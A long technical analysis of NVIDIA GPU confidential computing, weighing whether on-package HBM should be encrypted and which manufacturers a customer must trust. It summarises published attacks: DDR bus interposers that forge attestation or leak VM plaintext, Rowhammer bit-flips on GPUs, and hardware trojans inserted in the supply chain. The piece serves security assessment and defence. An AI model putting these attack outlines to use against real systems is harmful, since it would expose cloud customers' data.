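| Interposer wiring and HBM | Encrypted | Plaintext |
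| NVLink between GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Under the die rule, the customer trusts silicon that NVIDIA designed. A bad HBM stack could corrupt or lose data, but could not read it. Under the package rule, the customer also trusts the companies that made the stacks and interposer and assembled the package. A customer who assumes the die rule but buys a GPU that follows the package rule is trusting more companies than they realize. A strict die rule would also have other requirements, such as encrypting the traffic between Rubin's two compute dies.

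Blackwell follows the package rule. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode doesn't quite follow it, because it also trusts the NVLink wiring and the NVSwitch chips, which are outside the GPU packages. Blackwell no longer trusts them, which adds overhead. NVSwitch chips can do arithmetic on data passing through them. For example, when eight GPUs each hold part of a sum, the switch can add the parts and send back the total. Verma and Drean explain that a Blackwell switch in confidential mode receives only ciphertext, so it can't do the addition and the GPUs have to pass the parts among themselves. Large models need such sums after every layer. Verma and Drean count this among the main reasons why confidential mode has more overhead on Blackwell than on Hopper, and they expect it to last because it follows from where the trust boundary now lies.

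NVIDIA accepted a lasting slowdown to stop trusting the NVSwitch, a chip it designs itself, but continued to trust HBM, which other companies design and make. This choice makes sense as a defense against someone with a probe, because NVLink runs across a circuit board and HBM wiring does not, but it makes much less sense as a defense against a supplier.

Descriptions of Rubin are no more precise about whether it encrypts its HBM. VentureBeat wrote that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, "encrypts every bus". The thousands of wires between a compute die and its HBM are a bus by any ordinary definition, but VentureBeat names only the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink fabric. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the same rack as protecting "GPU execution, memory, and register states", but either firewalls or encryption could provide that protection for memory.

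### Whether the cores need plaintext in HBM

Some accounts present plaintext HBM as unavoidable. Gu and colleagues write that code and data "must ultimately be in plaintext within the GPU's device memory at runtime" for the GPU to process them. Jain and colleagues call the lack of encryption an architectural consequence of how GPUs compute. If this were right, NVIDIA would have had no decision to make, and the three premises would hardly matter.

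The claim is partly true. An arithmetic unit can't multiply two numbers under ordinary encryption and get a useful answer. Homomorphic encryption allows this but is far too slow for large models. The numbers therefore have to be in plaintext when they reach the core and, for practical purposes, in the registers and caches around it.

The memory controller sits between the cores and HBM, however, so it could encrypt data as it leaves the compute die for a stack and decrypt it as it returns. The cores would still work on plaintext. Gu and colleagues describe this arrangement in CPUs a few paragraphs before their claim about GPUs. An AES engine in the on-die memory controller encrypts and decrypts everything that passes between the CPU and a confidential VM's private memory.

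NVIDIA has done something similar with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a GPU that encrypts its traffic to GDDR7 memory while its cores compute on plaintext like any other GPU's. So NVIDIA can build a GPU that works with encrypted main memory. Gu and colleagues' sentence is wrong if "device memory" is taken literally, though perhaps they meant the term loosely, to include the caches.

NVIDIA lists plaintext in GPU memory as a reason for the H100's good performance but doesn't say that the H100 had to work this way.

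### What encryption at HBM speed would take

The remaining possible reason is overhead. Jain and colleagues say that encrypting HBM would add "prohibitive overhead on every memory access". Volos and colleagues say that an encryption engine and a Merkle tree, a structure for detecting altered data, would significantly reduce a GPU's memory capacity and bandwidth. Neither paper gives a measurement or calculation of the overhead, but a rough calculation for encryption alone is not hard.

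AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and AES-256 puts each block through 14 rounds of scrambling. A hardware pipeline can work like an assembly line with a station for every round, so that a new block enters on every clock cycle while the earlier blocks are still moving through. Suppose it runs at 2 GHz, which is a plausible speed for a GPU. Then one pipeline handles

16 bytes × 2 billion cycles per second = 32 GB/s

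and keeping up with the 8 TB/s of a B200 takes

8,000 GB/s ÷ 32 GB/s = 250 pipelines.

That is about 31 pipelines for each of the eight stacks. The H100, at 3.35 TB/s, would need about 105 in total. Rubin would need 600 at NVIDIA's current figure of 19.2 TB/s, or about 690 at the 22 TB/s that VentureBeat reported before NVIDIA lowered the figure. Each block would spend at least 14 cycles, or 7 nanoseconds, in the pipeline, which is small compared with the hundreds of nanoseconds that a read from GPU memory typically takes.

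Blackwell already encrypts NVLink at close to full speed. VentureBeat gives its NVLink bandwidth as 1.8 TB/s per GPU, equivalent to about 56 pipelines at 32 GB/s each. The 250 pipelines needed to encrypt HBM would therefore be between four and five times as much cipher hardware as NVIDIA already builds into each Blackwell GPU for NVLink. They would take up significant chip area and power on dies that are already as big as they can be, but "prohibitive" seems too strong a word for that.

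The impression that encryption must be prohibitively slow probably comes from software encryption. When NVIDIA launched confidential computing on the H100, it reported that encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU ran at only about 4 GB/s because the CPU did its share of the encryption in software. The H100's HBM is more than 800 times as fast, so software encryption couldn't keep up with it, and nobody proposes using it there.

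Volos and colleagues tested their design on NVIDIA Titan GPUs that had no AES hardware. Copying 64 MB to the GPU took 177 milliseconds with protection and 11 without. On one image-recognition benchmark, checking and decrypting commands contributed to an overhead of 35–41%. They estimated that a hardware engine would cut the decryption time for each command from 3 microseconds to about 30 nanoseconds, and the overhead to 5–7%. The estimate covers commands, not memory traffic, but it suggests that software measurements can greatly overstate the overhead of hardware encryption.

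Encryption alone hides data but doesn't detect changes to it. Detecting changes requires a stored tag for each block of memory. If a B300 kept an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data, its 288 GB of HBM would hold 256 GB of data and 32 GB of tags. If every read also had to fetch its tag, useful bandwidth would fall by 11%, from 8 TB/s to about 7.1 TB/s.

Even with tags, a malicious memory could return an old block with its old tag, and the two would match. To catch this, the GPU can count its writes to each block and include the count in the tag. But the compute die has room for only a small share of these counters, so most must go in HBM, where the malicious memory could roll them back too. The usual solution is the Merkle tree that Volos and colleagues had in mind. The GPU stores hashes of the counters, then hashes of those hashes, and so on up to a single value that never leaves the compute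 die. Checking one block can then take several extra reads. Caches on the die avoid many of these, but programs that access scattered memory addresses still slow down.

The two pessimistic statements are about different sets of protections. Volos and colleagues considered encryption, tags and a tree together, and their worry about capacity and bandwidth is reasonable. Jain and colleagues apply an even stronger word to encryption alone, which needs no extra memory if the cipher uses each block's address in place of a stored counter.

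NVIDIA may also have a business reason. It advertises confidential computing at up to 98% of normal performance. Language models tend to be limited by memory speed, so an 11% loss of bandwidth would break that promise for the customers who buy the most GPUs. The encryption would protect them against an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes. Given the first two premises, leaving HBM unencrypted was probably the right decision. This reasoning doesn't show that the decision would still be right if a supplier were the attacker.

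### How the design came about

In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports learning at a Consortium workshop in October 2025 that NVIDIA had begun researching confidential GPUs six years earlier, in about 2019, at a single customer's request.

The engineers who built NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing say it began with the question of whether the video protected region's method could also protect computation. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, had enough of the necessary components for a partial version.

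In the Ampere prototype, new firmware marked off a protected area of GPU memory. A single small security processor on the GPU could read from that area and write outside it, encrypting whatever it wrote. Any other engine that tried to write outside the area caused a fault. This kept a customer's data secret, but it did not hide the customer's code or stop an attacker from tampering with the data or code. NVIDIA named it Ampere Protected Memory to avoid confusion with full confidential computing, and worked with Microsoft to offer it to some Azure customers in a private preview.

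The engineers wanted the full version in the H100, but they say they asked for the necessary hardware late in the chip's development. The hardware they got included the encrypting copy engines and the register firewall. Early access followed in July 2023.

This history may explain Hopper's unencrypted HBM as well as the security argument does. The video protected region was always an access-control scheme over plaintext memory, and both of its successors kept that approach. Encrypting HBM would have meant reworking the path between the caches and the memory controllers, on which the chip's performance depends, when the design was nearly done. NVIDIA has not said that it considered this and ran out of time, so the explanation is a guess. It is also much weaker for Blackwell, because by then NVIDIA had time to add encryption to NVLink and to the memory path of the RTX PRO 6000, and it still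 left HBM unencrypted.

Graviton, an earlier academic design by Volos and colleagues, took a similar approach. It changed only the GPU units that receive commands and handle PCIe, and left the cores and memory controller alone. Volos and colleagues say this was possible largely because they assumed on-package memory was trustworthy. Their main concern about changing the memory controller was that it could slow everything down. HIX, another design from around the same time, focused on the connection between the CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues note that it did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory, so Graviton was the stricter of the two.

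Graviton (2018), one of the first papers to trust on-package memory, is also more open than NVIDIA about the limits of the assumption. Right after explaining why an outsider can't easily tap an interposer, Volos and colleagues describe an "emerging class of attacks" on stacked chips, in which the company that assembles the package inserts a trojan die between the GPU and its memory. That company would not need the everyday attack tools that NVIDIA wrote about five years later. Graviton treats the attack as out of scope and points to research on detecting such dies.

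## How hard it is to reach HBM after the package is sealed

A datacenter operator who wants a customer's data has physical access to the GPU and plenty of time alone with it. Plaintext HBM is safe from the operator only if it is hard both to tap the wires between the compute die and the HBM stacks and to reach the stacks' contents without opening the package. NVIDIA's claim about everyday attack tools is about the wires. Since 2025, researchers have shown how effective such tools are against the DDR modules that serve a server's CPU, and how little they cost.

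### Cheap attacks on DDR memory

A DDR module plugs into a socket, so an attacker can remove it and insert a small board, called a bus interposer, between the module and the socket. Every signal between the CPU and the module then passes through the board. Intel and AMD CPUs encrypt a confidential VM's data before sending it to the module, but four recent attacks got around the encryption.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. It targeted SGX, an Intel feature that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. According to Intel, the researchers used this to build a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for data with only a few possible values. They extracted the machine's attestation key, which took under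 45 minutes according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) extended the method to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. When a CPU signs something, it looks up entries in a small table, chosen according to a secret number. The researchers matched ciphertexts on the bus to table entries, worked out the number, and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature, on a machine that had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 CPUs, which have a newer feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from someone listening to the bus.

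Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampers with memory traffic. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the attack's board maps two addresses to the same DRAM cell after the machine's startup checks. The attacker can then replay valid ciphertext or move it to another location.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues announced a board that drops selected memory writes (*DDRop*, 2026). The memory keeps the old ciphertext, which still decrypts correctly, and the CPU cannot tell that it is out of date. On TDX, Intel's feature for confidential VMs, this gave the researchers access to any address in the server's memory. They could switch a victim's VM into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and have the hypervisor copy out its plaintext. They then restored the original ciphertext, and the VM kept running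 with its attestation status unchanged.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Plaintext reads and writes of SGX memory; false attestation for AMD confidential VMs |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that can sign false SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |
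| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Plaintext of another customer's TDX VM; forged TDX attestation |

The $159 covers parts but not design or assembly work. Chuang and colleagues say earlier research put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

Intel and AMD have treated physical attacks on memory as out of scope. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. It repeated that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Both companies also put DDRop outside their threat models, according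 to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Intel recommends a cryptographic integrity mode on its newer server CPUs to defend against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' VMs, but it would not stop an operator from starting a backdoored VM and forging the measurement that identifies it as trusted software.

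A better fix will probably take years. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the encryption engine with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organizations to vouch for their own machines, points out that Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write, and that Intel dropped it partly for performance reasons.

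A guarded datacenter makes it harder to install a bus interposer, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians with rack access, tampering during shipment, and legal compulsion as ways an attacker could still get in. The operator also already has physical access, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the operator.

### NVIDIA attestation with a borrowed report

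None of these attacks touches a GPU, yet TEE.fail undermined NVIDIA's attestation. Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to sign a statement that an ordinary machine was a genuine confidential VM, then presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They tried this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with Phala Network's dstack software. Both applications passed the NVIDIA check while running without any hardware protection.

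An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation doesn't need the GPU's own key. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere. The customer relies on the CPU's attestation to know that trustworthy software is presenting the report and sending data only to that GPU. With a forged attestation, the attacker can show the customer a true report about a GPU that the customer's data will never reach.

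### Why these boards do not fit HBM

All four attacks depend on a socket, which HBM doesn't have. The factory joins each stack to the interposer with tiny solder joints, which sit underneath the stack inside the package. Inserting a board between the stack and the interposer would require detaching the stack and reattaching it.

The contacts on a DDR module are a little under a millimeter apart, which someone with a soldering iron can manage. The vias in an HBM stack are 40 micrometers apart, roughly a twentieth of that distance, and the wiring on the interposer is even finer.

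HBM also has far more data wires. A DDR5 module has 64, not counting those for error correction, while a B200's eight HBM stacks have 8,192 in total. An attacker might settle for a sample, since plaintext can be read without building a dictionary of ciphertexts, but tapping 64 of the HBM wires would capture less than 1% of the traffic.

Chuang and colleagues could also watch only one memory channel at a time, so they modified the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. An operator can't do the same to a GPU in confidential mode, because the driver inside the customer's VM and the GPU's firmware decide where data goes.

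Signal speed may be less of an obstacle to probing HBM than the electrical load a probe adds. Each HBM data wire carries about 5 gigabits per second in an H100, similar to DDR5, and nearly 8 in a B200. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory bus down to suit second-hand lab equipment, but DDRop runs at full speed. HBM's driver circuits only have to push a signal a few millimeters, so a probe's load could easily garble it.

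NVIDIA's claim therefore holds for the tools it names. No plausible refinement of a DDR interposer would turn it into an HBM interposer.

### Opening the package

Failure-analysis laboratories have much better tools and routinely open advanced packages, as TechInsights did in its teardown of a Blackwell memory stack. But a teardown can destroy the GPU, and an attacker needs it to still work when it is back in the server, with a probe attached and a customer's data inside.

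Most of the wires an attacker would want to probe are hard to reach. The dies in this kind of package lie face down on the interposer, so removing the lid exposes their blank backs and leaves the wires hidden underneath. The probe would also compete for space with the cooler, which an H100 needs because it can draw 700 watts. Gu and colleagues warn that the chip would probably not survive. That seems right for a first attempt, but a patient attacker with a supply of GPUs could make several attempts. If a chip survived, its attestation report would look normal, since the report does not cover the state of the lid.

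Reading HBM signals may not require physical contact. Chip laboratories have laser microscopes that pick up signals in a working chip through the back of its silicon, and academic researchers have used them to extract secrets from FPGAs, which are chips that customers can reprogram. On a GPU, the natural target would be the HBM driver circuits at the edge of the compute die. These microscopes usually need a chip to repeat the same operation many times before the signal becomes readable. Success on FPGAs is weak evidence that they could follow thousands of fast wires on a hot GPU.

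Gu and colleagues survey known attacks on GPU hardware, including electromagnetic leakage, cache timing, weak isolation between users of a shared GPU, and code injection, but they list none that taps HBM.

### Data left in HBM, and the test ports

DRAM cells leak charge, so the memory controller has to refresh them constantly. Manufacturers guarantee HBM2's contents for only 32 milliseconds without a refresh, but most cells last far longer, especially when cold. In a cold-boot attack on ordinary memory modules, an attacker can therefore chill a module and move it to another machine before the data fades.

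HBM is very hard to move. Detaching a stack from the interposer would require heating its solder joints to more than 200°C, and heat makes the memory cells lose their data faster.

If the attacker left the stacks in place and restarted the GPU with their own software, the reset would trigger the firmware's memory wipe. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the hardware runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. To read leftover data, the attacker would need a flaw in that firmware or a path to the stacks that bypasses it.

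The test ports are the obvious candidates for such a path. An HBM base die has a test interface called IEEE 1500. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) used it to read the built-in temperature sensors of five HBM2 stacks on commercial FPGA boards, so the port works after packaging. Reading a temperature doesn't show that the port can read a customer's weights. Also, an FPGA user designs the circuits that connect to the stacks, while on a GPU, NVIDIA controls them.

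The HBM standard also provides direct-access contacts, which let a memory company test a stack after assembly without going through the processor. If a GPU maker ran these to the underside of the package and left them working, someone might be able to read HBM without opening the package. Confidential mode disables the GPU's JTAG port, but that doesn't settle what the stacks' own ports can do in a finished H100 or B200. NVIDIA could clear this up with one sentence in its documentation.

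### Flipping bits without opening anything

Rowhammer attacks run entirely in software. A program opens the same DRAM row thousands of times in quick succession, which drains charge from the neighboring rows until some of their bits flip, even though the program never writes to those rows.

Repeatedly opening rows of HBM cells can flip bits in neighboring rows. Olgun and colleagues tested six HBM2 stacks on FPGA boards and found flips in every row they tried. In the weakest row, the first bit flipped after they opened each of its two neighbors 14,531 times, which took 1.3 milliseconds. In the worst-hit row, 247 of the 8,192 bits flipped. Holding the neighbors open for as long as the standard allows, instead of closing them immediately, cut the number of openings needed by a factor of more than 200 on average.

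These results are for bare cells, because Olgun and colleagues had switched off error correction and refresh, which triggers the memory's built-in defenses. In one stack they found a defense that the HBM2 standard doesn't describe. It detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbors. They worked out how it operates and designed an access pattern that bypassed it.

The successful bit-flip attacks on real GPUs have been on GDDR memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, University of Toronto, 2025) reports eight flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6. One flip, in the exponent of a single weight, made that weight enormous and cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of data.

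*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) hammers memory much harder than earlier attacks, which were weakened because GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data. It spreads the requests out so that the GPU cannot merge them, and times them around the memory's defenses. With error correction off, this produced thousands of times as many bit flips, enough that two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. The A6000's error correction can detect two flips in a block but not repair them, and it can treat three as one and "repair" the wrong bit.

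Lin and colleagues used such errors to take full control of the host computer with error correction switched on. Finding the right spots took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, 2026.

| Study | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
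| Olgun and colleagues | HBM2 on FPGA boards, error correction and refresh off | Flips in every tested row |
| *GPUHammer* | GDDR6 (A6000), error correction off | 8 flips, or about 16 per GB |
| *GPUHammer* | HBM2e (A100) | No flips |
| Lin and colleagues | GDDR6 (four workstation cards), error correction off | 72,000–377,000 flips per GB |
| Lin and colleagues | GDDR6 (A6000), error correction on | 94 uncorrectable errors and 1 silent corruption in four memory banks |
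| Lin and colleagues | HBM2 (A30) | No flips |

Rowhammer flipped bits in every row of the HBM on the FPGA boards but flipped none on the GPUs. The most likely explanation is that the defenses were working on the GPUs, though the stacks may also differ. *GPUHammer* suggests that the A100's memory might tolerate more row openings, have a defense that the tested patterns didn't fool, or hide single flips through error correction inside the DRAM. The H100 and Blackwell GPUs have this on-die correction, which makes Rowhammer harder but doesn't rule it out, because several flips in one block can still defeat it.

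Confidential mode helps more, because *GPUHammer* assumes that attacker and victim share a GPU, and a confidential VM gets whole GPUs to itself. The operator can't run a program beside the customer's data, so the hammering would have to come from inside the VM, perhaps from a user of a service that runs strangers' code. Rowhammer also mainly corrupts data. It can reveal some, because whether a bit flips depends partly on the values stored around it, but copying a model this way would be slow.

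### What an operator would attack first

An operator with a limited budget would attack the CPU rather than the GPU. Weights and prompts pass through the confidential VM on their way to the GPU, and Gu and colleagues point out that compromising the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well. DDRop makes this possible on Intel servers for $159, with brief physical access to the rack. Encrypting HBM would add little protection against this attacker until servers also check that the contents of DDR memory are current.

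Cheaper targets also help explain why nobody is known to have tapped HBM in a working GPU, so the lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that it can't be done. Academic researchers choose hardware they can afford to break, and a ruined datacenter GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. The people best equipped to try, in chip companies and government laboratories, have little reason to publish. Cost estimates can also go out of date quickly, as the $170,000 figure for DDR did. The cost of attacking HBM may not fall the same way, because the DDR attacks became cheap by using an existing connector.

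The lack of Rowhammer flips on HBM GPUs is even weaker evidence. *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor* each tested only one GPU model with HBM, neither tested HBM3 or HBM3E, and *GPUThor*'s hammering patterns were tuned for GDDR6. The highest reported flip rate on GDDR6 rose from 16 per GB to 377,000 per GB in a little over a year.

The evidence supports trusting on-package HBM against a technician, a thief or a dishonest operator with ordinary equipment, but with less confidence against a well-funded laboratory that can afford to destroy GPUs while developing an attack. A customer facing such a laboratory should assume that it could tap the HBM of a particular GPU, though it would have to repeat the work for each one.

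## Who makes the HBM, the interposer and the finished package

A factory engineer who alters the design of an HBM base die once, before production, changes every stack that uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of tamper resistance in AI chips, treats a backdoor that affects a whole production run as the more serious threat from nation states. The risk to a customer depends on which companies could make such a change and whether anyone would.

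### From DRAM wafer to server

NVIDIA designs its GPUs and pays other companies to make them. The manufacturing section of NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 annual report lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of its silicon wafers, and SK hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. It also lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package final products. The section doesn't match companies to particular GPUs, so those details come from teardowns, analysts and trade press reports that rely heavily on unnamed sources.

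The work starts at the memory company, which makes the DRAM dies, thins them, stacks them on a base die, tests the stack and ships it as a finished part. For the H100 that was mostly SK hynix, which The Korea Herald's *Speed over scale* calls NVIDIA's primary supplier in earlier generations. TechInsights found Micron's stacks in a B300. Rubin uses HBM4 from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory* gives industry estimates of 60–70% for SK hynix and 25–30% for Samsung, with Micron supplying the rest.

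NVIDIA tests a supplier's stacks before it orders them in volume. Samsung's HBM4 had to pass at 10 and 11 gigabits per second on each wire. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) reports that SK hynix sent large volumes of paid samples and that no major problems appeared in final validation. These tests show whether a stack stores data reliably at full speed. Neither article mentions a search for extra circuits.

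TSMC makes the compute dies for all three generations. It uses a 4-nanometre process for Blackwell and a 3-nanometre one for Rubin, according to 魏's article in a Taiwanese investment weekly, *Vera Rubin台鏈大補丸 AI教父黃仁勳讚賞神隊友*. TSMC also makes the interposers. The H100's interposer is a single slab of silicon, while Blackwell and Rubin use CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges inside the interposer carry the densest wiring.

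Assembly has two stages. In the first, chip-on-wafer, the assembler attaches the compute dies and HBM stacks to the interposer. In the second, wafer-on-substrate, it bonds the interposer and everything on it to the package substrate. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor have long done the second stage under licence from TSMC. TSMC has kept most of the first stage but reportedly plans to outsource much more of it.

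The chip-on-wafer stage matters most for security, because it is the last time anyone handles the HBM, the interposer and the compute die as separate parts. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that NVIDIA would need 595,000 wafers of this packaging in 2026 and that TSMC would handle 510,000 of them, mainly for Rubin, according to *封裝從技術戰打到產地戰 台積電、輝達共築 AI 晶片新版圖* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*. The bank expected ASE and Amkor to package the rest, for NVIDIA's CPUs and car chips.

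That division may not last. The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors* quotes an unnamed executive who says that NVIDIA is putting billions of dollars into packaging capacity at SPIL. NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. If SPIL starts attaching HBM to GPUs, customers will have to trust it too.

| Step | H100 | B200 and B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
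| DRAM dies, stacking, stack test | Mostly SK hynix | Mostly SK hynix, also Micron and Samsung | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Base die | The memory company | The memory company | TSMC for SK hynix; Samsung for itself; probably Micron for itself |
| Compute die and interposer | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| Chip-on-wafer | Mostly TSMC | Mostly TSMC | Mostly TSMC |
| Wafer-on-substrate | TSMC, ASE, SPIL or Amkor | Same | Same |
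| Final test | KYEC, among others | Same | Same |
| Board build | Hon Hai, Wistron and others | Same | Same |

KYEC is a Taiwanese test house whose work includes burn-in, which means running chips hot for hours to weed out those that would fail early. Once the boards are made, a server maker such as Supermicro builds the finished machine. The B300 that TechInsights took apart came in an ASRock server.

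Some GPUs are sent back for repair. A repair shop can't replace a failed HBM stack, so it generally swaps the whole GPU. A dishonest shop could substitute another genuine GPU, but the customer would see a different certificate. Governments can also add stops to a GPU's route. NVIDIA's licence to sell the H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory, to certain Chinese customers required every unit to be inspected in the United States before delivery. As of February 2026, NVIDIA had earned nothing from those sales.

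### What each company could change

A company needs the right design files as well as access to the part to plant a trojan. Engineers turn a chip's circuit design into a layout, a map of every shape on the silicon. The layout is used to make masks, the plates that print those shapes onto a wafer. A company that controls the circuit design can add a trojan that carries through to the layout and masks. A company with only the layout has to fit extra shapes into the finished layout.

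That difference decides the ranking in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST. The paper adapts a list of production stages from Areno's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020), a paper for Intel, and scores how dangerous different groups of colluding insiders would be. A designer, an integrator (who combines circuit blocks from several sources) and a manufacturer working together score 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. The scores only give an order, but the reasoning is sound, because the designer knows which inputs almost never occur and can pick one as the trigger.

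Rekhi and colleagues treat these as separate parties who would have to conspire. In HBM3E, they are departments of one company, which also tests the stack. A memory company acting alone would therefore rank at the top of the scale.

A trojan circuit inside a die has to be added before packaging, but the company that assembles a package of many dies could add an extra die. Volos and colleagues left this attack out of scope in 2018.

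| Company | What it holds | What it could change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory company | Circuit designs, layouts and test programs for the stack, and usually the masks | Any die in the stack | No later company has a design to compare with |
| TSMC, making SK hynix's base die | Layout and masks | The base die | SK hynix |
| TSMC, making the compute die and interposer | Layout and masks | Either part | NVIDIA |
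| Chip-on-wafer assembler | Finished dies and assembly drawings | Swap or add a die | NVIDIA or the test house |
| Test house | Working GPUs and test programs | Pass a bad part, but not alter its silicon | NVIDIA, by retesting |
| Board and server makers | Finished packages | Parts outside the package | NVIDIA or the customer, by inspecting the board |

The memory, in the first row, is the weak point because NVIDIA has only a specification and its own test results to rely on. A stack with a dormant trojan could meet the specification and pass the tests.

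### How HBM4 changes the base die

Up to HBM3E, memory companies designed their own base dies and made them on their DRAM production lines, according to TrendForce. Those dies do little more than pass signals through. HBM4 doubles the number of data wires and runs them faster, and logic made on a DRAM process is too slow and power-hungry for that, so memory companies are moving their base dies to the kind of process that foundries use for processors.

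TSMC makes the base die for SK hynix's HBM4 on a 12-nanometre process, according to DIGITIMES. Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre line at its foundry division. Reports conflict on who makes Micron's. Tom's Hardware says routing HBM4's connections on a DRAM process was close to impossible, and names Micron among the companies that worked with TSMC. TrendForce cites a Korean report that Micron would stay with its DRAM process for HBM4 and move to TSMC only for HBM4E, the next version. The second account is more specific and fits Tom's Hardware's *Micron teams up with TSMC to deliver HBM4E, targeted for 2027*, which presents the TSMC base die as something new.

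The change brings TSMC into SK hynix's stack, but customers already had to trust TSMC because it makes the compute die. Separating design from manufacturing also lets SK hynix compare TSMC's dies with its own layout. Samsung still designs and manufactures its entire stack itself.

Newer processes also leave more empty space on the base die, which has to be about as large as the DRAM dies above it (more than 100 square millimetres) however small its circuits are. According to TSMC figures in AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*, the same logic takes 39% as much area at 5 nanometres as at 12, and uses 35% as much power at the same speed.

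A trojan hardly needs the room, though. A 12-nanometre process fits very roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a trojan of 10,000 transistors would take up

10,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.0003 square millimetres,

or about three millionths of the die. Older base dies had space for that too. The bigger change is probably in camouflage. In a die that mostly passes signals through, a block of unexplained logic would look odd to anyone who examined it, and a base die full of logic gives it much more to hide among.

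The next step is custom base dies. TrendForce reports that NVIDIA plans to design its own, probably made by TSMC, to take back control from the memory companies. Trial production on a 3-nanometre process was due in the second half of 2027, and the dies would take over some of the GPU's functions. The NVHBM design that NVIDIA announced in August 2026 fits this plan. Micron is also offering custom base dies at a higher price.

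If NVIDIA designed its own base die, it could check the die in the same way as a compute die, which would remove the weak point in the table above. The memory company would still make the DRAM dies, but these are much less suited to complicated logic. The drawback is that a saboteur working on the custom die would know it was going into an NVIDIA GPU, which they can't know when working on a standard base die.

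### Counting the companies behind one GPU

NVIDIA designed the B300 that TechInsights took apart. TSMC made the compute dies and interposer and probably attached the HBM stacks, which Micron made. ASE, SPIL or Amkor may have bonded the interposer to the substrate, and a test house such as KYEC probably ran the final tests. A contractor such as Hon Hai or Wistron built the board, and ASRock built the server. That makes seven companies, not counting suppliers of the substrate, chip-design software and factory equipment.

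A customer who cares about secrecy doesn't have to trust all seven equally. Plaintext passes only through silicon from NVIDIA, TSMC and Micron. The substrate and the board carry encrypted traffic, at least on Blackwell. The customer might also have to trust the wafer-on-substrate company, if the HBM stacks' test contacts run down into the substrate and still work.

If the GPU encrypted everything that left the compute die, a customer with a single GPU would have to trust two companies, NVIDIA and TSMC. Plaintext HBM adds a third, the company that made the memory. A customer with thousands of GPUs usually can't choose whose memory is in them, and so has to trust SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as well as NVIDIA and TSMC.

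Leaving data in plaintext on the interposer doesn't add another company to trust, as long as TSMC does the chip-on-wafer work. A malicious TSMC would do better to attack the compute die, which holds the keys. If TSMC outsources that work, the interposer becomes a separate concern because the outside packager must also be trusted.

### Precedents, proven and disputed

No trojan in a commercial HBM stack or GPU interposer is publicly known. The proven cases of tampering involve simpler products, and states were behind them.

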